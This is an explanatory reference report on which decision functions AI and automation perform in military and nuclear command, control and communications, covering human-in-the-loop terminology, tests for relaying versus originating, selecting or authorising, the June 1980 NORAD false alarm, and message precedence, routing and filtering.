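# Which military decision functions AI systems may perform in command, control and communications

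## What are command, control and communications?

In command, control and communications (C3), command is the authority to direct armed forces, control is the means of steering them as events unfold, and communications are the links that carry reports and orders. Every armed force has some form of C3, whether it relies on runners and flags or on satellites. AI can be used in any of the three.

Command is authority over people. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996), a commander receives official authority from law and rank, and earns personal authority through skill, character and example. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that separates the responsibility, authority and accountability a commander holds from the work of deciding and leading.

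Much of command consists of setting intent. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines the commander's intent as a short statement of an operation's purpose and of the situation that should hold when it ends. A good statement lets a captain whose orders no longer fit the situation decide what to do without asking. Army commanders also delegate some decisions and keep others. They may delegate authority but not responsibility, so a commander still answers for a subordinate who misuses delegated authority. The Army wrote that rule with human subordinates in mind, though it is hard to see how giving the task to a program would relieve the commander of responsibility.

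The meaning of control is less settled. An older US joint definition, which the Marine Corps reprints in its *MCDP 6 Notes*, treats control as pressure that makes people "respond as directed". The Marine Corps itself prefers to treat control as feedback, in which reports show the commander the gap between the goal and the situation, and the commander adjusts. On this view, a commander who has sent an order and heard nothing since has exercised command but has little control. The feedback sense is more useful for judging software, because a program that handles reports before they reach the commander affects control even if it never issues an instruction.

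*Command and Control Theory*, a later chapter of the same U.S. Marine Corps manual, describes command and control as a cycle called the OODA loop, in which a commander observes, orients (works out what the situation means), decides and acts. Acting changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. Each commander in a force goes through this cycle, some faster than others.

Computers have long been part of command, control and communications. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment of the late 1950s, one of the first computer networks, which connected early-warning systems to the centres that controlled fighter-interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. By 1996 the Marine Corps assumed that only a computer could steer a guided missile in flight, but that devising tactics and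 strategy required skilled people.

Communications are the links: telephone lines, undersea cables, radios, satellites and the aircraft that pass signals on. They carry information that helps a commander understand the situation and directs the forces that carry out the decision. One message often does both. A call for artillery fire is a request, but everyone who hears it also learns where the enemy is. The links are also targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on command and control notes that China and Russia have developed strategies to disrupt the Pentagon's ability to make decisions, and that the Pentagon is modernising its systems as a result.

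### From a sighting to an order and back

Suppose a drone films a line of vehicles on the road to a bridge that a brigade plans to cross tomorrow. A report goes up the chain of command, a decision follows, an order comes back down, and the unit that carries it out reports what happened. Software may be used at every stage.

| Stage | At the bridge | What software may do there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A drone films vehicles on the road | Choose where the drone looks; find and label vehicles in the pictures |
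| Reporting | An operator reports twelve armoured vehicles heading south | Write the report; choose its route, its urgency and its readers |
| Building the picture | Intelligence staff put the sighting on a map with others | Merge duplicates, fill gaps, estimate what the column is going to do |
| Preparing options | Planners propose an air strike, an artillery barrage or blowing up the bridge | Draft, score and rank the options, or leave some out |
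| Deciding | The commander picks the air strike | Recommend one option; apply a rule that the commander set beforehand |
| Ordering | Staff write the order and send it to a squadron | Turn the decision into targets and timings; check that the order is genuine |
| Acting | Pilots attack the column | Guide the weapon; in some weapons, pick the target |
| Reporting back | The squadron reports, and the drone looks again | Judge the damage; update the map |

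The decision row gets the most attention, but much depends on the other rows in the fictional battle that opens the Marine Corps manual. An enemy armoured column drives unseen into the middle of the Marines' sector because somebody had earlier studied the terrain and judged it impassable, so hardly anyone was watching it. Software that assigns drones and satellites to areas would make that sort of judgement all day.

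A helicopter crew then finds the column by chance. Standard procedure is to radio an air support centre, but bad weather has disrupted that link all day, and the pilot expects that the message would take a long route to the front and that some people along the way would doubt it. He lands beside a company instead and tells its captain in person. Because the captain hears the news first, he can start working out how to turn his battalion towards the enemy.

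Headquarters staff see a battle only through other people's representations of it. In the story, a colonel cuts off a new intelligence officer who has brought pages of data. He wants to know what the enemy is up to and whether his tanks will bog down in the mud, not read lists of sightings. His demand is reasonable, and it means that someone else must interpret the data before he sees any of it. Elsewhere in the story, a battalion commander finds a small valley on his electronic map that looks like a perfect approach and orders a platoon up it, but the valley is full of thorn bushes that the map does not show.

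Deciding and ordering can also be hard to separate. Near the end, an exhausted general declines to read the new operation order. His chief of staff knows his intent, so she reads the two pages, initials them and has them sent at once. The U.S. Army defines an order as a communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. By that definition the document is plainly the general's order, although he has not read it. Such delegation is ordinary between staff who have served together. Whether it would be acceptable to delegate the same task to a program is a separate question.

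Feedback can fail even when every radio works. For example, a platoon leader ordered to attack a hill reports that it is deserted and that the bombardment is unnecessary. Her company does not want to upset the battalion's timetable, so it tells her to carry on, and the guns shell an empty hill for five minutes. The map at headquarters shows no sign of the problem. Each field radio sends the unit's position automatically whenever someone presses the transmit button, so the symbols on the map keep moving without anyone making a report.

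### Nuclear command, and the means of exercising it

For nuclear weapons the United States has a standard vocabulary. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a handbook chapter, defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the President's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, defines its five functions along these lines:

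- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that come before any use of nuclear weapons.
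- Force direction: carrying out decisions to launch weapons, to stop an operation, or to destroy or disable weapons.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, links, procedures and people through which the President's direction reaches the forces. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. He assigns the five functions to NC2, but the U.S. Department of Defense assigns the same five to NC3. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) of the nuclear C3 system describes that system as including the systems that people use for the five functions, which is probably the most sensible description. Because usage is inconsistent, "AI in NC3" can mean a program that manages traffic on a satellite link or one that prepares the options a President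 will see.

Nobody designed the system as a whole. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components, which different services added over decades. The system has to meet what planners call the always/never requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a President's launch order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order.

The warning side of the system follows the pattern of the bridge example. The U.S. Department of Defense divides it into four steps: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. In surveillance, satellites and radars detect and report an event. Correlation combines those data with intelligence. In the warning step, staff use automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites to check whether the information is valid. Assessment estimates how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America, it rests on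 sensor data and the judgement of the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. To make that judgement safer, the system looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, to confirm the same event. The assessment then goes to the President over an emergency conference call. If the President orders a strike, the order passes through the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon to the crews who control the weapons.

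Automation is therefore already part of the warning chain, and people are assigned to question its output. A pledge that a human will always make the launch decision covers decision-making and perhaps force direction, but not situation monitoring or planning, which produce most of what the person deciding will know.

### The software and the person beside it

Four kinds of software are relevant to this report. Fixed-rule software follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as sending any missile warning to the duty officer first. A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as tank or lorry, using patterns it learned from labelled examples. A language model is trained on a very large body of writing and generates text by predicting likely continuations, so it can summarise reports or draft an order. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own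 sources, tools and actions.

These systems fail in different ways. An engineer can read a fixed rule and see what it will do, but a classifier's patterns are much harder to read, so its users depend on testing. A language model can include something in a summary that none of the reports contained. An agent may cover several rows of the table above in a single task, which makes it difficult to say afterwards which stage the task belonged to.

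Official definitions of AI group most of these functions together. The Pentagon definition that Hepworth and colleagues quote covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives that humans have set. They object that some AI does none of these. For example, a system that merges sensor data into one shared map may only describe the situation. They accept that such a map influences the commander who looks at it, but reply that all information does. That reply is fair if the program shows everything it receives, but weaker if it leaves some of the data out.

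People usually describe the human role by its relation to a loop, which is one cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it before the system acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop it. A person on the loop who has only two seconds to object is effectively out of the loop.

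According to Cortino and Murphy, the phrase "human in the loop" rests on the premise that humans are the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers on lethal force. They also report that the United States, in its response for a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, objected to the phrase because many platforms already in common use involve very little human interaction. As the table shows, a loop label also describes only one person's relation to one step. The brigade commander at the bridge may be in the loop for the air strike, on the loop when a classifier labels the vehicles, and out of the loop when software decides which road the drone should watch. Someone who says that the system "has a human in the loop" may be describing only the air strike.

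### Why the name of a product settles little

Rules on military AI apply to functions. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and depends on whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". But products are named for their general purpose. "Decision support system" can describe any software that gathers, ranks or proposes information or options for a person who decides, from a program that draws a map to one that gives an officer a single target to approve.

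The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, which Cortino and Murphy quote, includes "advanced decision support technology" among the measures for protecting future nuclear command systems. The phrase does not make clear whether the technology would watch for missiles, revise war plans or advise the President. Applying a rule requires knowing whether a given component relays a message, originates it, selects among options or authorises an action.

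Command, control and communications are also hard to separate in hardware. The US Navy's E-6B relays presidential orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centres, which makes it a communications aircraft. According to the US Department of Defense, it can also launch Minuteman III intercontinental missiles.

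## What separates relaying a message from originating, selecting or authorising an action?

A component relays a message when it passes it on without changing its content, its recipients or whether it counts as an order. Originating means creating a report, warning, recommendation or order that no person or sensor had put into the network. Selecting means choosing among targets, options, units or recipients, or narrowing the choice that others see. Authorising means giving permission for a proposed action to go ahead.

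Relaying a message includes preserving its standing, such as whether it is a suggestion or an order. A planner's suggestion to blow up a bridge and the brigade commander's order to do so may use the same words. Software that forwards the suggestion in the format of an order has done more than relay it, because it has changed what kind of message it is.

In the earlier bridge example, a radio relays the drone operator's report. A classifier originates a report when it labels blurred shapes as tanks, and a planning program selects options when it shows the commander three possible strikes out of thirty. The commander authorises the strike. A single product may do several of these jobs, and a change in procedure may give it a new one even if its code stays the same.

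### Stages and levels of automation

Research on how people work with automated machines offers a starting point. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages:

- Information acquisition: sensing and registering data, such as pointing a radar and recording its echoes.
- Information analysis: drawing inferences from the data, such as predicting where an aircraft is going.
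- Decision selection: choosing among possible actions.
- Action implementation: carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A warning system may collect and analyse data with almost no human help and still leave the decision to an officer. The paper also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer who used to search photographs for missile launchers but now checks a machine's list of them has a different job and may be worse at it.

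For decisions and actions, the same paper sets out a scale of ten levels:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts automatically and always informs the person afterwards.
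8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop.

Critics object that the scale has only one dimension, as if more automation always meant less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Another weakness in military planning is that somebody has to compose the "complete set" of options at level 2. If a planning program never generates the option of blowing up a bridge, the commander can choose freely among the other options but cannot see that one is missing. The program is nominally at level 2 but has narrowed the choice, as at level 3.

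The four stages also do not correspond to the four roles. Originating mostly happens in analysis. Selecting happens in decision selection, but also in acquisition, when software chooses where to point a drone's sensors. Relaying and authorising have no stage of their own, because the stages describe processing, and permission depends on who holds authority over whom.

### Who decides, who talks to whom, who knows what

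*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) distinguishes command from control by intent. Control may reassign roles and resources within the bounds that command has set, but only command may change the intent. On this account, a program that moves a drone from one road to another within the commander's guidelines is exercising control, but it would be exercising command if it replaced the commander's objective with a different one, even if it never operated a weapon.

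Alberts and Hayes compare approaches to command along three dimensions: who has the right to decide what, who communicates with whom, and who has which information. Alberts and Vassiliou, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, use the same dimensions to analyse command-and-control failures. Alberts and Hayes also observe that a choice of action is normally "the result of a collection of decisions, not an individual one". An investigator may therefore find no single point at which a machine decided, even if software shaped the outcome at several points.

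Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, apply the three dimensions to AI agents. They argue that fielding an agent shifts all three at once, often without anyone in the organisation deciding that it should:

- An agent that chooses which sources to query gains decision rights, because its choice settles what information the commander has to reason from.
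- An agent that hands tasks to other agents mediates exchanges that staff officers used to have with each other.
- An agent that keeps a memory from one watch to the next gives the incoming operator information that operators previously did not have.

In a scenario invented by Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains the shared map of a naval task group and queries ships, aircraft and submarines according to its own assessment of where the gaps are. The agent influences which contacts people look at, though few officers would call it a targeting tool. The argument is plausible, but Richard and colleagues reasoned from the properties of agents and did not test any agent in a headquarters.

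### Three tests

Neither framework gives a direct answer about a particular component. The three tests below are a working device of this reference and not doctrine.

- **Content.** Does the output hold only what an authorised sender put in? If it holds anything more, the component originates. A sensor counts as a sender here.
- **Counterfactual.** Would a different output change who acts, on what or when? If so, the component selects.
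- **Authority.** Does anyone treat the output as sufficient permission? If so, the component authorises, whatever its manual calls it.

The counterfactual test should consider only outputs that the component could have produced from the same input while working properly. Otherwise even a field telephone would count as selecting, because garbling any order changes what happens next. A telephone has only one correct output for a given input, while a ranking program has as many as there are defensible ways to weight its criteria.

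The authority test also excludes relaying. A pilot who acts on an order relayed by radio is relying only on the permission of the person who sent it.

| Component | Content: only what the sender put in? | Counterfactual: would another output change the action? | Authority: do people treat it as permission? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay for signed messages | Yes | No, apart from delay and routing | No, the permission is the sender's | Relays |
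| Language-model summariser | No, it writes new sentences | Yes, if readers skip the originals | Not usually | Originates and selects |
| Target-ranking tool | No, it adds scores | Yes, if staff start at the top | Depends on local procedure | Originates and selects, and sometimes authorises |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | No, it adds tracks and threat judgements | Yes, it picks the target and the moment | Yes, within limits the captain set | Originates and selects; authorising is disputed |

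Relaying a signed message is the easy case. The sender's equipment computes a digital signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A relay without the secret key cannot change an order undetected, but it can delay the order or send it by a longer route without invalidating the signature. Whether such choices count as decisions depends on what the software is free to choose.

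Suppose a summariser receives three reports about the column near the bridge. The first counts twelve armoured vehicles, the second describes some of them as possibly civilian lorries, and the third mentions two trailers carrying boats. The summariser writes "twelve armoured vehicles moving south". Everything in that summary comes from the reports, but it leaves out the doubt about the vehicles and the boats. The boats matter most, since they suggest that the enemy may cross the river without using the bridge. A second run of the same model on the same reports might have mentioned them. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, agents at different levels of command exchange natural-language summaries instead of structured data. Each summary becomes the next agent's input, so agents at higher levels cannot see what a lower-level summary left out.

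Whether a target-ranking tool in effect selects targets depends largely on the staff's workload. If the tool ranks 200 targets and the staff have time to examine them all, the ranking only affects the order in which they work. If they have time for only 20, the ranking in practice removes the other 180 from consideration, even though they are still on the screen. Whether the tool in effect authorises strikes depends similarly on procedure. If staff may strike any target scoring above 0.9 without further review, the score acts as permission. The officer who wrote that rule is responsible for this, but the tool's scores determine which targets the rule covers.

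Ships have automatic missile defences because an incoming missile leaves the crew little time to confer. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers the last 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. In automatic mode, the system detects the missile, tracks it, classifies it as a threat and fires.

### Cases without a clean answer

The captain who switched on the ship's automatic mode permitted a whole class of engagements before any missile had appeared. One could say that the captain authorised every shot and the system only selected targets, which keeps responsibility with a person. One could also say that the captain authorised a kind of action and the system authorised this instance of it, because no person checked whether the object was a missile. This second description is more informative if the object turns out to be an airliner.

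An accurate record would name both the person who set the rule and the component that applied it. The claim that the person authorised the action is more convincing when the rule is narrow, for instance one that covers fast objects on a collision course during the next hour, and weaker when the rule is broad and has been in force for months. The US definition of an autonomous weapon does not settle who authorised the action, because it refers to selecting and engaging targets but not authorising. The Soviet Perimeter system, which was meant to let launch orders go out after an attack had killed the leadership, raises the same question about nuclear weapons.

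A summariser that picks five sentences from forty reports and reproduces them word for word passes the content test. But it still selects which sentences to pass on, so no single test is enough.

The line between a sensor and the software behind it is also somewhat arbitrary. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems in which rule-based software identifies missile launches from sensor data and sends the result to human operators for validation. The software originates a claim when it infers a launch from the heat a satellite recorded, and then relays that claim to the operators. Treating the satellite and the software separately is better than treating them as a single sensor that only relays, because the identification is the step most likely to be wrong. Such software is often deterministic, meaning that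 the same input always produces the same output, which makes it easier to check but does not make it a relay.

A warning system that sends nothing has in effect reported that nothing is happening, so the tests must also cover cases where a system produces no output.

The authority test is the hardest to apply from documents because it concerns what people do. A manual may describe a display as advisory while officers act on it within seconds. An assessor would discover this only by watching the officers or reading the logs afterwards.

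### Authentication is not authorisation

Authenticating an order means proving who sent it and, usually, that nobody altered it on the way, whereas authorising an action means giving permission for it. The two are easy to confuse because the same message often carries both the proof and the permission.

A squadron leader might send a genuine message ordering a strike that only the brigade commander has the authority to order. The message passes every signature check but does not authorise the strike. A genuine intelligence warning from the right headquarters is not an order either. If an enemy records yesterday's signed order and retransmits it today, the signature is still valid, so a careful system also checks a time or serial number. Conversely, a commander with full authority might give a lawful order using expired codes, and the crew would rightly refuse to act until they could verify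 it.

Software can authenticate a message far more easily than it can establish whether the order in it is authorised. It can check a signature with a calculation on the message itself, but checking authority requires knowing who currently holds which powers, what the rules of engagement allow, and whether the situation still matches the one the order assumed. A green tick beside a message shows only who sent it, but a tired operator may take it to mean that the order is also authorised.

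Authentication does not show that a message is true. If a fault corrupts a report before the equipment signs it, the corrupted version will carry a valid signature. Something close to this happened in the American missile warning system in 1980, when false reports of an attack reached the bomber force over a genuine circuit from headquarters.

### The false alarm of June 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed data from warning satellites and radars. It sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data straight to all four posts, so officers outside Colorado could compare NORAD's figures with the sensor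 data.

The fullest account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators whom the chairman of the Armed Services Committee asked to investigate. It reports that at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of any launch. Shortly after the first indication, SAC's duty controller ordered all alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

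The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Later, the display at SAC showed Soviet land-based missiles on their way, and then the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. The duty officer at the Pentagon convened a conference of the command posts, and then a higher-level threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. As a side effect of the second conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off as a routine precaution, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

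Officers at all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

NORAD then ran its equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

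Investigators traced the fault to one integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer. The multiplexer was separate from the computer that analysed sensor data, and put that computer's results into message form for transmission. It sent filler messages continuously to show that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different fields and for different command posts.

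The multiplexer was designed as a relay. On 3 June it failed the content test because it originated a warning of missiles that no person or sensor had reported. Originating the warning required no intelligence. The multiplexer did not select anything, since the counterfactual test excludes random faults. The authority test gives the most troubling result. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force upon any indication of missile attack, so a number on the display was sufficient permission to start engines.

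It was nowhere near enough to launch an attack. Hart and Goldwater stress that sending the bombers on a nuclear mission would have taken many more steps, all under senior civilian and military leaders. They conclude that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people caught the machine's mistake. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were more critical, writing in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements can be true, since a crisis can fall well short of a launch. But the senators' praise for human judgement fits the later minutes of the incident better than the first ones, when the controller was following an instruction that left little to judge. The command posts also seemed confused once they knew the data were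 false, and the senators doubted whether the posts could have coped with a real attack that followed stray data.

The auditors blamed the false warnings on insufficient software checks of outgoing messages. GAO (1985) later told Congress that lax test procedures had contributed to them along with the faulty chip. The auditors described the communications segment as the most critical element of NORAD's computer system because it controlled all communications. Before June 1980, NORAD could not see what it was transmitting to the other posts.

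False indications were routine in the warning system. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and 147 about possible threats. Sensors triggered the great majority of these by picking up heat or objects that resembled missiles. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that computers or communications equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records. Staff had much more practice in doubting sensor data than in doubting the equipment that relayed it.

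The repairs dealt with several parts of the problem:

- New programs traced each message through its preparation, to confirm that what went out matched what had gone in.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what the other command posts were receiving.
- The filler message became an ordinary line test with no missile counts in it. The old one had combined two statements, that the line was working and that there were no missiles.
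- According to GAO, NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warnings, which put a person back in the position of sender.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the force.

The last change revised an instruction so that a number on Strategic Air Command's display, which had previously been enough reason to start the bombers' engines, would usually only prompt a check.

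Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the Pentagon keep the job of judging whether an attack is under way separate from the job of responding to it. Nobody they questioned disagreed, but they found little or no formal study of the question.

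## When does routing, filtering or prioritising messages become a decision?

Handling a message becomes a decision when software can handle it in more than one way and the choice affects something scarce, such as link capacity, a reader's time, or the minutes left before an order stops being useful. If a link has spare capacity, a program that sorts messages changes very little because every message leaves within seconds. On an overloaded link, the same program determines which reports a commander reads before acting. The code is identical in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from the code alone whether the program decides anything that matters.

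Armed forces rationed their communications links by precedence, the urgency grade on a military message, long before anyone thought of using AI to do it.

### Who sets the urgency of a message

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Government and Public Correspondence Telecommunications Precedence System* (1978) defines precedence as the order in which messages and calls go through the system. The grades below come from *ACP 121(G)*, a 2004 allied communications manual that a newer edition has replaced.

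| Grade | Typical messages | Target time to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | First contact with the enemy; recall of aircraft about to bomb friendly troops | Under 10 minutes |
| Immediate | Follow-up contact reports; orders to commit a reserve force without delay | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| Priority | Situation reports from a front where an attack is impending | 1 to 6 hours |
| Routine | Supply requests; periodic intelligence reports | 3 hours to the start of the next working day |

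Flash messages go ahead of everything else, and operators interrupt lower-grade transmissions to let them through. Within a grade, messages go in the order they arrived. The US Defense Department's worldwide message network once had a level above Flash for the most urgent command messages. The Department of the Army's *Record Communications and the Privacy Communications System* (1990) set a target of under three minutes for that level, and only the national command authority and designated commanders could use it.

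A person sets each message's precedence grade. Under *ACP 121(G)*, that person is the releasing officer, who approves the message for sending. Under the Department of the Army regulation, the writer assigned the grade and the releasing officer checked it. At Army headquarters, nobody below directorate level could release a Flash or Immediate message. The Army evidently regarded sending a message ahead of others as a use of authority, since it tied the right to do so to seniority.

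A message's grade covers only how it is handled, not what the recipient should do about it or how important it is. A Flash message may be a report, a request or an order. In the allied manual, plans for a future operation are Routine and a request for news of an aircraft in flight is Immediate, though the plans may matter far more.

The system works only if senders use the high grades sparingly. If every sender marks every message Immediate, the grades no longer distinguish one message from another and the queue falls back to order of arrival. Users are asked in both the allied manual and the Code of Federal Regulations to choose no higher grade than they need, which suggests that senders have long graded messages too high.

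### Fixed-rule queues and learned rankings

A fixed-rule queue sorts messages by urgency grade and time of arrival, without reading the text. Any set of waiting messages has one correct order, and anyone with the log can work out afterwards why a message went when it did. The releasing officer judges how urgent each message is and the queue only applies that judgement, so the queue is relaying messages, not making a decision.

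A learned ranking gives each message a score based on the wording, the sender, the location or anything else in the data. Developers might train it on records of which messages officers opened first in past exercises. The program can then put one Immediate report ahead of another, or a Routine report ahead of both, and there is no single correct order to check its output against. If none of those exercises involved a river crossing, the program may have learned to give messages about boats low scores, including a report of boats on trailers near the bridge. Mishra and Reiner write that planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Most learned rankings do not meet that standard, which a fixed-rule queue meets easily.

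Suppose 12 messages a minute arrive on a link that can send 10. Two are left over every minute, so after half an hour 300 have gone out and 60 are waiting. Sorting cannot change those totals, but it does change which 60 are waiting:

- In order of arrival, everyone shares the delay. A message that arrives in the thirtieth minute has 60 ahead of it and leaves six minutes later.
- With fixed grades, the lower grades bear the delay. If three of the 12 are Immediate and nine are Routine, the Immediate messages leave almost at once and all 60 of those waiting are Routine. A new Routine message waits about eight and a half minutes, because Routine traffic gets only seven places a minute.
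- With a learned score, the lowest-scoring sixth of the traffic does not leave at all while the overload lasts. Messages with better scores keep arriving and going ahead of it.

A link that transmits messages in order of arrival eventually transmits them all. If an overloaded link uses a learned ranking instead, low-ranked messages may never be transmitted, so the ranking acts as a filter with a cut-off that nobody chose. A report just below the cut-off may still be in the queue when the battle is over, and the officer who sent it has no reason to suspect this. Fixed priority grades can cause the same problem if urgent traffic alone fills the link, but then the officers who graded the messages caused it, and any of them can resend a message at a higher grade.

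The allied manual also lets a commander respond to overload by imposing MINIMIZE, an instruction to cut normal traffic drastically so that vital messages get through. The authority to do so comes with command, and the communications officer only advises. Releasing officers must then ask whether current operations will suffer if a message is not sent. If operations would not suffer but the information still has to travel, it goes by mail or courier. Senders therefore know at once that they need another route. A machine-learning system that ranks messages on a full link rations traffic in a similar way, but no commander orders it and the sender is not told.

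### Choosing a path and choosing a recipient

At a 2025 symposium, Major General Ty Neuman, who directed plans and requirements at US Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed using AI to route messages in nuclear command, control and communications. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him as wanting AI to determine "the fastest and most secure pathway" for a message from the national command authority to a "shooter", such as a bomber or a missile submarine. He argued that a human operator could not do this, because signals would be going in a hundred directions and the operator would not know which of them an enemy had compromised.

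The fastest path and the most secure path may be different paths. Suppose that for each path the software estimates *p*, the probability that the message arrives in time, and *c*, the probability that an enemy intercepts it or interferes with it. It could then choose the path with the highest value of

*p* − *λc*

where *λ* (lambda) is a weight that states how bad a compromise is compared with a late arrival. Here are two invented paths:

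| Path | Arrives in time (*p*) | Compromised (*c*) | Score if *λ* = 0.5 | Score if *λ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Cable, then radio | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.895 | 0.85 |

The satellite is the better route when the weight is below 1, and the cable is better when it is above 1. Estimating the two probabilities is technical work that software may well do better than a tired operator, but choosing the weight requires military judgement. If an order recalls bombers, a late arrival could be disastrous and interception may hardly matter. An order that moves a submarine to a new patrol area can perhaps wait an hour, but an enemy who reads it may find the submarine. A single fixed weight would be wrong for at least one of these orders. If a commander sets the weight for each class of message, the software applies a rule, but if the software infers the weight from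 past traffic, it decides for the commander whether to risk delay or interception.

Existing procedure divides the work in much the same way. Technicians choose the path, but if a choice would trade secrecy for speed, a commander has to make it. Under *ACP 121(G)*, the communications service normally chooses the means of communication along the whole route, and the sender does not. If there is no time to encrypt a classified message, only the commanding officer or an authorised representative may allow staff to send it in plain language, and must approve each such message separately. Top Secret messages may not be sent in plain language at all.

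According to TWZ, a president facing an incoming attack would have tens of minutes at best, and many options would work only within certain windows. A nuclear order sent by a slow path could arrive after its window has closed. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured the same symposium that a human, the President, would always decide whether to use the weapon, but his assurance does not cover how the order travels. Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, to make sure that the data being transmitted is exactly right, because AI is only as good as the data it receives. That person can check the text of a message but, by Neuman's own argument, cannot check the choice of path.

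Sending the message over both paths avoids much of the problem. If the two paths fail independently, the chance that neither delivers it in time is one in a thousand. The chance of a compromise on at least one path is about 11 per cent, slightly higher than with the satellite alone.

Automatic routing has also been pursued outside nuclear command. DARPA (2021), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Mission-Integrated Network Control on the grounds that staff still configured military networks by hand, which caused errors and did not scale. Mary Schurgot, who led it, told Federal News Network that her team had split the problem into discovering network resources, configuring them into a path, and fitting the result to the mission. The goal in DARPA's *Mission-Integrated Network Control* is for critical data to reach "the right user at the right time". Finding the path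 is routing, but working out which data are critical and who the right user is would be selecting, unless the sender has already specified both.

Software that chooses who receives a message is nearly always making a decision. Suppose a company calls for artillery fire and two batteries are in range. If the software picks the battery, it has chosen who fires, whereas if the company names the battery and the software sends the call by satellite instead of radio, it has chosen only a path. Adding an addressee usually has a smaller effect but may also change what happens. Under the allied manual, some addressees must act on a message and others receive it for information, and anyone who forwards a message must tell the new addressees which applies to them. A program that added addressees by itself would be deciding whether each of them had to act.

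Automatic addressing can still be harmless. The Department of the Army regulation describes a number that stands for a fixed list of 16 or more recipients. The equipment replaces the number with the list, but a command has already chosen the recipients.

### What a filter removes

A filter determines whether anyone sees a message. Mishra and Reiner describe language-processing software that can search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. Such software becomes a filter if analysts read only what it flags.

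Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 reports in a day, 20 of them urgent. A filter catches 95 per cent of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average, it leaves one urgent report unseen and passes on the other 19 along with about 100 that are not urgent, so roughly five out of six flagged reports are false alarms.

The filter is still very useful. At a minute per report, one person could read the flagged reports in two hours, but would need about a week of nonstop reading to get through all 10,000. If the staff instead read 120 randomly chosen reports a day, they would find an urgent one about every four days.

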